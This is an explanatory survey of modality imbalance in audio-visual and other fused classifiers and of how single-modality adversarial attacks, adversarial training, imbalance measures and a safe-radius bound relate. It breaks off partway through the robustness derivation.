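# Modality imbalance and the robustness of fused multimodal models to attacks on a single input

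## What are fusion models, single-modality attacks and adversarial training?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes several kinds of input, or *modalities*, at once, such as sound, video frames, optical flow (the motion between successive frames), text, or depth readings from a laser scanner. A *fusion model* is a network that combines features from two or more modalities into one prediction. Engineers use fusion models in self-driving cars, medical imaging and audio-visual speech recognition. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) describes two expected benefits. Complementary inputs should raise accuracy, and overlapping inputs should let one sensor stand in for another that fails.

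The second benefit is less certain than the first. An attacker who alters only the soundtrack of a video can often make an audio-visual model misclassify the whole clip. Many fusion models also learn one modality well and leave the others under-trained, which researchers call *modality imbalance*. Several groups have tried to correct this imbalance, partly to make models more resistant to attack. Rebalancing might raise accuracy under the worst attack, or it might only move the weak point to another input. Distinguishing these outcomes requires careful definitions of "attack" and "worst".

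### Encoders and fusion

The running example here is the audio-visual classifier from *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (Tian and Xu, 2021). Each modality has its own *encoder*, a network that turns raw input into a vector of features. A one-dimensional convolutional network encodes the audio waveform, and a ResNet, a standard image network, encodes a video frame. The model joins the two feature vectors end to end and passes the result through one fully connected layer and a softmax, which turns scores into class probabilities. Tian and Xu trained it on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of about 15,500 ten-second YouTube clips in 27 classes of human action, such as chopping wood or tap dancing. Fusion improved accuracy on clean test clips to 72.42%, compared with 66.08% for a video-only model and 35.99% for an audio-only model.

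This design is *late fusion*: each modality has its own encoder, and the features meet only at or near the final classifier. When the final layer is linear, as in the models that Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, the class scores are a plain sum:

$$h(x) = W^{(1)}\phi^{(1)}(x^{(1)}) + W^{(2)}\phi^{(2)}(x^{(2)}) + b$$

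Here $\phi^{(m)}$ is the encoder of modality $m$, $W^{(m)}$ is the block of classifier weights that acts on its features, and $b$ is a constant. An attack on the audio leaves the video term unchanged, but nothing in the sum limits the audio term. If the video gives the true class a lead of 3 points over its nearest rival and the audio adds 1, an attack that lowers the audio's contribution to −5 reverses the decision, even though the video still favors the true class.

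In *intermediate fusion*, the streams exchange information at hidden layers, before the final classifier. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, write both designs as $h(g_1(x_1),\dots,g_k(x_k))$, where the $g_i$ are encoders and $h$ is a fusion network that may have several layers. Some transformers mix the streams even earlier, so sound and image both influence every internal token, and the sum above no longer describes these models. The usual way to train all these kinds of model is *joint training*, in which the encoders and the fusion layers learn together from one loss.

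### Perturbations and the gradient attacks

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change $\delta$ to an input, chosen to make the model err. The size of the change is measured by a norm and limited by a *budget* $\epsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number, so every pixel or audio sample may move by up to $\epsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker may concentrate most of the change in a few numbers.

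Why such small changes do damage is easiest to see in a linear model. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, consider a weighted sum of $n$ inputs with average weight size $m$. An attacker who shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight of 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, the sum moves by 15, though no pixel has moved visibly. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and they turn it into the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

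$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $y$ the true label. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network. The version for an $\ell_2$ budget, the *fast gradient method* (FGM), divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs: $\delta = \epsilon\,\nabla_x L / \|\nabla_x L\|_2$. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists it as "Fast Gradient $L_2$".

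A single step trusts the gradient at the starting point, and the loss surface bends. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each, and projects the result back into the allowed set $S$ whenever it leaves it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The difference is large in the running example. With the audio under attack and the video clean, Tian and Xu's model has 33.38% accuracy under FGSM but only 6.22% under PGD. *Robust accuracy*, the share of test examples that a model classifies correctly under a stated attack, thus depends on how thoroughly the attack searches, and a measured value is only an upper bound on the true one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times from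 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. The conjecture doesn't cover attacks that use no gradients. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a digit classifier against three kinds of perturbation at once. It appeared to resist gradient attacks of all three kinds but fell to 52% accuracy under gradient-free ones.

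### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* means training on perturbed examples generated against the current model. Mądry and colleagues state its goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. In practice, for each batch, the training program runs FGSM or PGD against the current model, replaces the clean inputs with the perturbed ones, and updates the weights by gradient descent. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a milder version, in which clean and perturbed examples each contribute half of the loss. On handwritten digits, it cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with PGD, Mądry and colleagues reached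 more than 89% accuracy on digits under the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. They also found that robust networks need to be much larger than networks that only classify clean data.

The guarantee covers only the set $S$. With several modalities, $x$ becomes a collection $\{x_1,\dots,x_M\}$ and $\delta$ a collection $\{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_M\}$, in the notation of *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Defining $S$ then requires choosing which of the $\delta_m$ the attacker may use and how large each may be.

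### Which inputs the attacker may change

The narrowest threat is a *single-modality attack*. Yang, Lin and colleagues define it for modality $i$ as the perturbation that maximises the loss while all other inputs, written $x_{-i}$, stay fixed:

$$\delta^{(i)}(x, y; f) = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x_i + \delta,\, x_{-i}),\, y\big)$$

They consider this the realistic case for physical sensors, since a camera and a laser scanner that share no hardware seldom fail together. The argument is weaker for media files, because someone who uploads a video controls both its sound and its frames and can run a *joint attack* on all modalities at once. A joint attack has either a shared budget or separate ones. Yang, Wei and colleagues measure one $\ell_2$ length over the audio and video changes together. Tian and Xu give each input its own budget, $\epsilon_a$ and $\epsilon_v$, and obtain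 the single-modality attack by setting one of them to zero. Zhang and colleagues split a budget using weights that sum to 1, so modality $m$ may change by at most $w_m\epsilon_m$.

To see how much these choices matter, suppose the loss is linear in both inputs, with a gradient of length 4 in the audio and 3 in the video, and the attack budget is 1 in the $\ell_2$ norm.

| Threat model | Constraint | Largest rise in loss |
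|---|---|---|
| Audio alone | $\lVert\delta_a\rVert \le 1$, video clean | 4 |
| Video alone | $\lVert\delta_v\rVert \le 1$, audio clean | 3 |
| Both, one shared length | $\lVert\delta_a\rVert^2 + \lVert\delta_v\rVert^2 \le 1$ | 5 |
| Both, budget divided by weights | $\lVert\delta_a\rVert \le w$, $\lVert\delta_v\rVert \le 1-w$ | 4 |
| Both, separate budgets | $\lVert\delta_a\rVert \le 1$, $\lVert\delta_v\rVert \le 1$ | 7 |
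| One modality missing | no budget; the input is absent | set by the model alone |

If the weights sum to 1, the attacker does best by putting all the weight on the audio, so the joint attack is no stronger than the better single-modality attack. Tramèr and Boneh prove a closely related result for linear classifiers, where an attacker who blends two kinds of $\ell_p$ noise does no better than one who picks the more harmful kind for each input. Blending may still help the attacker against real networks, which are not linear.

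Results from different rows are therefore hard to compare, especially when the budgets also differ. Yang, Wei and colleagues report that a jointly trained model on Kinetics-Sounds keeps 26.8% accuracy under joint PGD with a budget of 0.5, but only 11.0% under PGD on the audio alone with a budget of 1.0. At equal budgets, a joint attacker could use the audio-only attack, so accuracy under the strongest joint attack cannot be higher than under the strongest audio attack.

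A *missing modality* test removes one input, so no attacker chooses the damage. This can hurt a model more or less than an attack does. The same model scores 23.0% with the audio absent and 11.0% with the audio under attack, so the attacked audio does more harm than no audio. With the video frames absent it scores 48.0%, compared with 61.6% when they are attacked at budget 1.0, because a bounded attack leaves most of the video's content usable.

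Budgets also have no common unit across modalities. Yang, Lin and colleagues allowed changes of 8/256 per pixel, 0.8 in the audio input, and one replaced word per sentence of text, and there is no principled way to convert between these. Zhang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by perturbing the encoded features instead of the raw inputs and setting each budget to a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the feature vector's length. However, such an attacker has to modify values inside the model, so results in feature space do not directly show how the model would respond to altered sound files or images.

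### Two ways to measure the worst case

Once there is one attack per modality, there are several robust accuracies, and two ways to take the worst of them. *Worst single-modality accuracy* is the lowest of the separate figures. *Any-modality accuracy* is the share of examples that stay correct whichever single modality the attacker picks. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the model classifies an example correctly under the worst perturbation of modality $i$, and 0 otherwise. Then

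$$\text{worst single-modality} = \min_i \mathbb{E}[s_i], \qquad \text{any-modality} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min_i s_i\big]$$

and the second can never exceed the first. In the first measure the attacker commits to one modality for the whole test set; in the second the attacker chooses afresh for each example. Kim and Ghosh's training loss takes its maximum over sources, and in their linear analysis the loss is already an average over the data, which puts it with the first measure. The second carries over from Tramèr and Boneh, who define it for types of perturbation (pixel noise, rotations) and argue that it is the more natural metric for security.

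Suppose an audio attack breaks 40 of 100 test clips and a video attack breaks 30, so worst single-modality accuracy is 60%. If the 30 clips that the video attack breaks are all among the 40, then 60 clips survive either attack and any-modality accuracy is also 60%. If the two groups share no clips, the attacker can break 70, and any-modality accuracy is 30%. The two separate accuracies don't determine where in that range a model lies. Clean accuracy narrows the range a little, because clips that the model gets wrong without any attack count as broken in both groups. If clean accuracy is 80%, the groups share at least 20 clips, and any-modality accuracy is at least 60 + 70 − 80 = 50%.

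The gap between the two measures matters for rebalancing. In the fully overlapping case, both stand at 60%. If a new training method evens out the two weaknesses so that each attack breaks 35 clips, with no clip broken by both, worst single-modality accuracy rises to 65% but any-modality accuracy falls to 30%. A paper that reported only the separate accuracies would present this change as progress.

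Averages can also mislead by favouring a model that ignores one input. On Kinetics-Sounds, Tian and Xu attacked with FGSM at a budget of 0.06 per input and averaged accuracy over the audio, video and joint attacks. Their undefended fusion model averaged 23.61%, while a video-only model averaged 34.50% because the audio attack cannot affect it. Tian and Xu recognised this problem and added a score that also counts clean accuracy. The fusion model does better on worst single-modality accuracy, with 26.35% against 18.72% for the video-only model. Any-modality accuracy would not clearly favour either model. It is 18.72% for the video-only model and, based on the published figures, could be anywhere from roughly 8% (accuracy under the joint attack) to 26% for the fusion model.

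### The protection that fusion was expected to give

Experiments mostly contradict the hope that a fusion model can withstand an attack on one input by relying on the others. The reasoning behind that hope is that if the sound and the picture both show that someone is chopping wood, corrupting one leaves the other, and with three modalities the clean ones outnumber the corrupted one. Kim and Ghosh describe this hope for cars that carry both cameras and laser scanners. But when Tian and Xu ran PGD on the audio alone, their fusion model fell to 6.22%, while a video-only model scores 66.08% on the same clean video. Yang, Lin and colleagues found similar collapses in three-modality models for action recognition and object detection, and smaller but still large losses in sentiment analysis.

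Kim and Ghosh's linear example shows why ordinary training does not prevent this. Two inputs each carry some private information and a copy of one shared component, and the target depends on the shared component with weight $c_3$. A model can take that component from the first input with weight $\Delta$ and from the second with weight $c_3 - \Delta$. Every value of $\Delta$ fits clean data perfectly, so something other than the clean loss has to determine the split. If $\Delta$ is close to zero, an error in the second input's copy enters the prediction with almost the full weight $c_3$, and the intact copy in the first input contributes almost nothing.

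## Why does a fused model come to prefer one modality, and how is the preference measured?

Kim and Ghosh's linear example leaves open how a model splits its reliance between modalities. In a trained network, gradient descent determines the split, and it tends to favour the modality that lowers the training loss sooner. In late fusion, this happens because the gradients of both encoders share a term.

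### One error term for two encoders

Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, derive this term for a late-fusion audio-visual classifier with a linear final layer. Its score for class $c$ is $f_c = W^a_c\phi^a + W^v_c\phi^v + b_c$, with softmax probability $p_c$, and the cross-entropy loss is $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. Differentiating gives the predicted probability minus the label:

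$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_c} = p_c - \mathbf{1}[c=y]$$

Let $r$ be the vector of these errors over all classes, and $\theta^a$ the parameters of the audio encoder. The chain rule then gives the audio gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W^a} = r\,(\phi^a)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta^a} = \Big(\frac{\partial \phi^a}{\partial \theta^a}\Big)^{\top} (W^a)^\top r$$

The video gradients have the same form, with $v$ in place of $a$. The video affects the audio gradients only through $r$. Once the video has pushed $p_y$ close to 1, $r$ is close to zero and the audio side receives almost no update, even if its features are still poor.

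A small calculation gives a sense of scale. Take one training clip, two classes, and encoders that each output one fixed number: 3 for the video and 1 for the audio. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight that starts at zero, and the two products add up to the lead $\ell$ of the true class over its rival. The error is $1/(1+\exp \ell)$. A weight grows in proportion to the error times its input $s$, so the modality's contribution to the lead grows in proportion to $s^2/(1+\exp \ell)$. The video's contribution therefore grows nine times as fast as the audio's. When the total lead reaches 5, the video supplies 4.5 of it and the audio 0.5, and the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007. An audio-only classifier that trains for the same time, with the same small steps, keeps a larger error for longer and gets much further:

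| Classifier | Lead of the true class | Probability of the true class |
|---|---|---|
| Fused, both contributions | 5.0 | 99.3% |
| Fused, video contribution only | 4.5 | 98.9% |
| Fused, audio contribution only | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| Trained on audio alone | 2.6 | 93.2% |

In a real network the encoders also learn, which probably widens the gap. The audio encoder's gradient contains $W^a$ as well as $r$, so small audio weights in the classifier also make that gradient small. But the error is computed separately for each clip, so clips misclassified from the video still produce a large error, and the audio encoder can keep learning from them. This stops when a large network memorises its whole training set, because the error is then small on every clip.

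Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on VGGSound, a set of ten-second clips with visible sound sources, sorted into 309 classes. Their fused model reached 49.1% accuracy, compared with 44.3% for audio alone and 31.0% for video alone. They then froze each encoder of the fused model and trained a new classifier on its features. Both encoders did worse than networks trained on one modality alone, and the gap was larger for the visual encoder. A fused model can thus outperform models trained on either input alone and still contain two under-trained encoders. On CREMA-D, a set of short clips of actors speaking with different emotions, the fused model scored 51.7%, below the 52.5% for audio alone.

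The derivation requires late fusion with a linear final layer. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) finds the same separation between modalities in the output of a two-layer network and attributes it to late fusion by concatenation. If the streams exchange information earlier, the video can also affect the audio gradients through other routes.

### Overfitting, competition and greedy learning

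The shared error explains why an encoder may stop learning early, but not which modality gets ahead or why a fused model can perform worse than a network trained on only one of its inputs. In principle, the fused model should do at least as well, since its classifier could set the extra modality's weights to zero and match the single-input network.

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard?*, found that this solution is not what training reaches. On Kinetics, a benchmark of 400 human actions, a network that saw only the video frames scored 72.6%. Adding audio lowered accuracy to 71.4%, adding optical flow lowered it to 71.3%, and adding both lowered it to 70.0%. Training accuracy was almost always higher for the fused networks, so they had learned patterns that did not carry over to new clips. Wang and colleagues measure this with the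 *overfitting-to-generalisation ratio*:

$$\mathrm{OGR} = \left|\frac{\Delta O}{\Delta G}\right|$$

Here $O$ is the gap between validation loss and training loss, and $\Delta G$ is the fall in validation loss between two checkpoints. If training loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0 while validation loss falls from 2.2 to 2.0, the gap grows by 0.8 and $\Delta G$ is 0.2, so the ratio is 4. Audio overfitted most on Kinetics and video least, so no single training schedule suited both. Stopping early to keep the audio stream from overfitting left the video stream underfitted. The drop did not occur on a subset of AudioSet, a collection of labelled sound events, where the fused network reached a mean average precision of 36.5, compared with 29.1 for audio alone and 22.1 for video alone.

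*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves that joint training can neglect a modality. It analyzes a late-fusion network with one-layer encoders and fixed output weights, trained on two modalities that each consist of a sparse mixture of class features plus noise. In each modality $m$, a small share $\mu_m$ of examples carries too weak a signal to identify the class. A network trained on one modality reaches zero training error, learns that modality's features properly, and errs on only about that share of new examples. The jointly trained network also reaches zero training error, but for each class usually only one modality's encoder learns the feature.

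The competition begins at the random initial weights. Let $\Gamma$ be the largest correlation between any neuron of an encoder and the feature of a given class. Early in training it grows roughly as

$$\Gamma_{t+1} \approx \Gamma_t + \eta A\,\Gamma_t^{\,q-1}, \qquad q \ge 3$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $A$ is roughly constant, and $q$ comes from the activation function. Because growth depends on a power of the current value, a small head start becomes a large one. With $q=3$, equal signals, small steps and starting values of 0.011 and 0.010, the larger correlation reaches 1 when the smaller is still only about 0.1. The loss then falls, and the losing encoder remains near its initial state until training has almost converged. A stronger signal makes a modality more likely to win, but Huang and colleagues prove that even a much weaker modality keeps a chance that isn't negligible.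 Two training runs on the same data may therefore end with different preferences.

The fused network's test error is then approximately $p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2$, where $p_m$ is the probability that modality $m$ wins. Suppose the first modality is too weak on 2% of examples and wins with probability 0.8, and the second is too weak on 10% and wins with probability 0.2. The fused error is about 3.6%, worse than the 2% of a network trained on the first modality alone. The proof covers only this simplified model. Huang and colleagues prove only that the losing modality's encoder has an error of at least $1/K$ for $K$ classes, about the error from getting one class entirely wrong, although they describe the encoder as close to random guessing.

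Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, propose that a multimodal network comes to rely on whichever modality it learns from fastest. They studied intermediate fusion, where each modality has its own branch, prediction and loss, and modules between the branches pass features across. A branch can therefore lower its loss by using the other modality's features instead of learning from its own. The late-fusion derivation does not carry over directly, because the two branches do not share one softmax error.

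In the most informative experiment, networks received two identical copies of one input. Individual networks often depended far more on one copy than the other, but neither copy was favoured on average. When the two inputs were different, networks on average favoured one of them. This fits the proof by Huang and colleagues, in which chance determines which of two equally strong signals a network learns to rely on, and a stronger signal is more likely to be learned.

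A network can learn quickly from a modality that is of little use on new data. Wu and colleagues built a digit task with a grey image and a coloured one, in which colour predicts the digit well in training but poorly in validation. A network trained on grey images alone reached 99% accuracy, one trained on coloured images 41%, and the fused network 45%. They also found that a stronger penalty on weight size increased the imbalance between two views of 3D objects. Such penalties are a standard treatment for overfitting, the problem Wang and colleagues describe, so treating it this way could worsen the imbalance Wu and colleagues describe.

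In all three accounts, a network can fit its training data while using its inputs badly, but the explanations differ on what goes wrong in the weaker modality. Wang and colleagues argue that the audio stream on Kinetics learns too much that does not generalise, while the other two groups argue that the weaker modality learns too little. Both can happen in the same network at different times, but they require different remedies. Gradient Blending reweights the losses by overfitting, while OGM and PMR adjust how fast each modality learns.

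### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments complicate the idea that the strong modality always learns at the weak one's expense. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) tests a synthetic version of ImageNet with three modalities, each with access to a different share of the data. In the most uneven split, the shares were 1%, 1% and 99%. An image network trained on the third modality alone reached 74.4%, but the third encoder of the late-fusion network reached only 2.6%, and the other two encoders scored below 7%. The paper infers that the fused network reached zero training loss before any encoder had learned discriminative features. This result is compatible with the shared-error argument, which requires only that the training error vanish, whether through recognition or memorisation. In less uneven splits, the encoder with more data did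 better, as the older accounts predict.

The early phase of training also seems to matter. *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) studies three systems that look for defects in colour images and depth readings. It tracks the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a network's predictions respond to small changes in its weights. In all three, one modality suppressed the other, even though the suppressed modality performed well when trained alone. Blurring the input images early in training caused performance losses that longer training did not repair. Peng and colleagues had described the neglected encoder as needing further training, but if the early phase is decisive, extra epochs at the end may come too late.

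Researchers also disagree about what counts as imbalance. In *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise*, Xu, Kou and colleagues (2025) argue that many balancing methods treat all modalities as equally important and suppress the strong one without good reason. Their method gives larger updates to modalities that contribute more, judged by both present value and room for improvement. They report 79.30% on CREMA-D, higher than earlier balancing methods. This result supports their training method but does not settle the dispute, because the method also compresses each modality's features, especially those of modalities that contribute little, and some of the gain may come from that compression.

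### Measuring the preference

A trained model's preferred modality is the one whose removal or corruption reduces its accuracy the most. By this test, Yang and colleagues' jointly trained model prefers audio, because losing the audio reduced its accuracy more than losing the video frames did. However, published results conflict over which modality dominates Kinetics-Sounds. "Removal" can also mean several operations, which measure different things.

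The simplest way to measure the preference is masking, which means replacing one input with zeros and running the trained model again. The encoder may never have seen such an input in training, so part of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Another option is to retrain the network with one input set to zero and the architecture unchanged. *On the Benefits of Early Fusion in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2020) reports that the audio and visual versions of such a network performed differently. Retraining shows what the architecture can learn from one modality, but not how much a model trained on both uses it.

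Wu and colleagues avoid zeros by using averages. To find how much the colour branch of a hand-gesture network depends on depth, they first measure the branch's accuracy $A(f_0)$ with both inputs present. They then replace the depth features in every fusion module with their average over the training set, which removes all information about the particular clip, and measure the accuracy $A(f_0')$ again. The *conditional utilization rate* is the relative loss:

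$$u(\text{depth}\mid\text{RGB}) = \frac{A(f_0)-A(f_0')}{A(f_0)}$$

A branch whose accuracy fell from 80% to 30% would have a rate of about 0.63. Wu and colleagues measured 0.63 for depth given colour (RGB) and 0.01 for colour given depth, so the colour branch took most of its accuracy from depth, while the depth branch gained almost nothing from colour. The measure requires a separate prediction from each branch and works only after training, so during training Wu and colleagues use a substitute that compares the sizes of the gradients, relative to the weights, in different parts of the network.

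The *Perceptual Score* (2021) measures a model's reliance on a modality as the normalised difference between its accuracy with all modalities and its accuracy with that modality's influence removed, averaged over examples. The score is negative when the modality misleads the model more than it helps. To remove a modality's influence, the method permutes its features across examples, so a clip of tap dancing might receive the sound of wood being chopped. This gives the model a realistic input, which replacing the features with zeros would not. But if the replacement comes from another clip of the same class, it still supports the right answer, and the score understates the model's reliance.

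All these tests remove one modality from the full set, which causes trouble when modalities overlap. If two inputs carry the same information, a model that uses both may lose nothing when either disappears, and both seem worthless. *Shapley values*, from cooperative game theory, address this by averaging a modality's added value over every subset of the others. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Modality Equilibrium Matters*, write the contribution of modality $i$ among $n$ as

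$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[P(S\cup\{i\})-P(S)\big]$$

where $P(S)$ is performance with only the modalities in $S$. For two modalities, this is the average of the gain from adding audio to nothing and the gain from adding audio to video. The accuracies that Tian and Xu report for separate networks on Kinetics-Sounds give a worked case: 35.99% for audio, 66.08% for video and 72.42% for both, with chance at 3.70% for 27 classes. Audio receives ½(35.99 − 3.70) + ½(72.42 − 66.08) = 19.3 points and video 49.4, which together make up the whole gain over chance. These numbers describe three separately trained networks, so they show how useful each modality is for the task. To measure one fused model's reliance, $P(S)$ would have to come from that same model with inputs masked.

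Shi and colleagues compute an imbalance score by summing each contribution's distance from a target of 100%. As written, the formula gives the same score when contribution shifts from one modality to another, as long as every contribution stays below the target. This is because Shapley values add up to the total gain in performance, so the score depends only on that total. Their reported scores are lower than the formula as written allows, so the implementation presumably rescales the contributions.

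Xu and colleagues use a measure that needs less computation, the average fall in the log-probability of the true label when one modality is absent. If the full model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and the reduced model gives it 0.6, the contribution is $\log(0.9/0.6) \approx 0.41$. Unlike accuracy, this measure detects a loss of confidence even when the prediction stays correct. But it again removes modalities only from the full set, so it undervalues those that carry overlapping information, and it requires training a new model for each missing modality.

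Even a Shapley value can miss inputs that are useful only together. *SHAPE* (2022) adds a score for cooperation between modalities and applies it to SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence alone gives 33.84% accuracy, about chance for three classes, and the second alone gives 66.32%. A late-fusion model reaches 69.77% with a cooperation score of 10.55, while a model that mixes the sentences at earlier stages reaches 84.91% with a score of 50.95. The first sentence's contribution also rises from 6.41 to 25.49, which shows that an input with little predictive value alone can contribute much more when the network can combine it with the other.

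### Information, encoder quality and weight in the decision

Low reliance on a modality has at least three possible causes, each of which needs its own test: the modality may carry little information about the label, its encoder may be poorly trained, or the classifier may give its features little weight.

| Property | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the modality | Train a network on that modality alone | VGGSound: audio 44.3%, video 31.0% (Peng and colleagues) |
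| Quality of its encoder after joint training | Freeze the encoder and train a new linear classifier on its features | VGGSound: audio 43.44%, video 15.56% (*On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*) |
| Weight in the fused decision | Inspect the classifier weights, or mask the input of the trained model | Kinetics-Sounds: 23.0% without audio, 48.0% without video (Yang and colleagues) |

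The encoder figures come from late-fusion networks in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023). The first two rows of the table come from different networks, so the comparison is rough, but the pattern is clear enough. Joint training left the audio encoder about as good as an audio-only network and the video encoder about half as good as a video-only one. The low reliance on video in VGGSound thus comes partly from the data, which the dataset's makers chose for their sounds, and partly from poor training of the video encoder.

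The design of the fusion layer can change encoder quality even when the inputs carry the same information. The same paper compares ways of fusing colour frames with optical flow on UCF101, a set of action videos. The optical-flow encoder scored 48.08% after training with linear fusion but only 7.72% after training with attention-based fusion, while the colour encoder hardly changed (75.66% and 74.84%).

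For the weight in the decision, Yang and colleagues split the lead of the true class $y$ over a rival $j$ into separate factors:

$$h_y - h_j = c_j^{(1)}\zeta_j^{(1)} + c_j^{(2)}\zeta_j^{(2)} + \beta_j$$

The *unimodal margin* $\zeta_j^{(m)}$ is the distance of modality $m$'s features from the boundary between the two classes, and $\beta_j$ is a constant. The *integration factor* $c_j^{(m)} = \|W_y^{(m)} - W_j^{(m)}\|_2$ sets how much a change in that margin affects the decision. A contribution of 4 can come from a margin of 4 with a factor of 1, or from a margin of 0.5 with a factor of 8. Yang and colleagues argue that preference affects both quantities, leaving the neglected modality with a small margin and giving the preferred one a large factor. Factors alone are hard to compare across modalities, because multiplying an encoder's features by 10 and dividing its classifier weights by 10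 leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts the factor to a tenth.

A balancing method can improve an encoder most when the encoder performs much worse than a network trained on its modality alone. When the two perform equally well, the encoder already extracts what such a network can, and the method can only adjust the weight of its features. Peng and colleagues found that even after their correction, the encoders in the fused model did not outperform the best single-modality networks. They suspect that changes to the optimisation alone cannot remove the imbalance.

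## Why can an attack on the preferred modality alone be enough?

The unimodal margin and the integration factor describe how a fused model decides about a clean clip. Under attack, the outcome also depends on how far a small change in the input can move the margin. Yang and colleagues combine these three quantities into a formula for a safe radius, a perturbation size below which the prediction cannot change. The formula shows how changing one input can overturn a decision based on two, and why the preferred modality is often the one to attack.

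### The safe radius and its proof

Take a clip with true class $y$ and one rival class $j$, and leave out the subscript $j$ from here on. The unimodal margin is

$$\zeta^{(m)}(x^{(m)}) = \frac{(W_y^{(m)} - W_j^{(m)})\,\phi^{(m)}(x^{(m)})}{\|W_y^{(m)} - W_j^{(m)}\|_2}$$

The numerator is what modality $m$ adds to the lead of the true class, and the denominator is the integration factor $c^{(m)}$. A negative margin means that the modality favours the rival. The lead, written $D$, is again the weighted sum of margins plus a constant:

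$$D(x) = c^{(1)}\zeta^{(1)}(x^{(1)}) + c^{(2)}\zeta^{(2)}(x^{(2)}) + \beta$$

To describe how a margin responds to an attack, Yang and colleagues use its *Lipschitz constant*, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. For modality $m$, this is the smallest number $\tau^{(m)}$ for which

$$|\zeta^{(m)}(x^{(m)}) - \zeta^{(m)}(x'^{(m)})| \le \tau^{(m)}\,\|x^{(m)} - x'^{(m)}\|_2$$

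With $\tau = 3$, an attacker who moves the input by 0.1 can move the margin by at most 0.3.

The proof starts from a tie. The scores vary continuously with the input, so no attack can lift the rival above the true class without passing a point $x'$ where the two scores are equal, and there $D(x') = 0$. Subtracting this from $D(x)$ removes the constant $\beta$, which no attack can change:

$$D(x) = c^{(1)}\big[\zeta^{(1)}(x^{(1)}) - \zeta^{(1)}(x'^{(1)})\big] + c^{(2)}\big[\zeta^{(2)}(x^{(2)}) - \zeta^{(2)}(x'^{(2)})\big]$$

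In other words, the changes in the two margins, each multiplied by its factor, have to use up the whole lead. A sum is at most the sum of the absolute values of its terms, and the Lipschitz inequality limits each term. Writing $\delta^{(m)}$ for the change to modality $m$,

$$D(x) \le c^{(1)}\tau^{(1)}\|\delta^{(1)}\|_2 + c^{(2)}\tau^{(2)}\|\delta^{(2)}\|_2$$

The paper also proves that neither margin rises at the nearest tie, but this inequality holds without that result. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $a_1b_1 + a_2b_2$ is at most $\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2}\,\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2}$. Applied to the right-hand side, it replaces the two separate lengths with the length of the whole perturbation:

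$$\|\delta\|_2 \ge \frac{D(x)}{\sqrt{(c^{(1)}\tau^{(1)})^2 + (c^{(2)}\tau^{(2)})^2}}$$

A shorter perturbation cannot produce a tie with class $j$. With more than two modalities, the sum under the root has one term for each modality. A guarantee for the clip needs the smallest radius over all rival classes, and the runner-up on clean data does not always have the smallest. For example, a rival that trails by 2.5 with a denominator of 6.1 gives a radius of 0.41, while one that trails by 3 with a denominator of 10 gives only 0.30.

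When the attacker changes modality 1 and leaves the other clean, the second term vanishes and the bound becomes

$$\|\delta^{(1)}\|_2 \ge \frac{D(x)}{c^{(1)}\tau^{(1)}}$$

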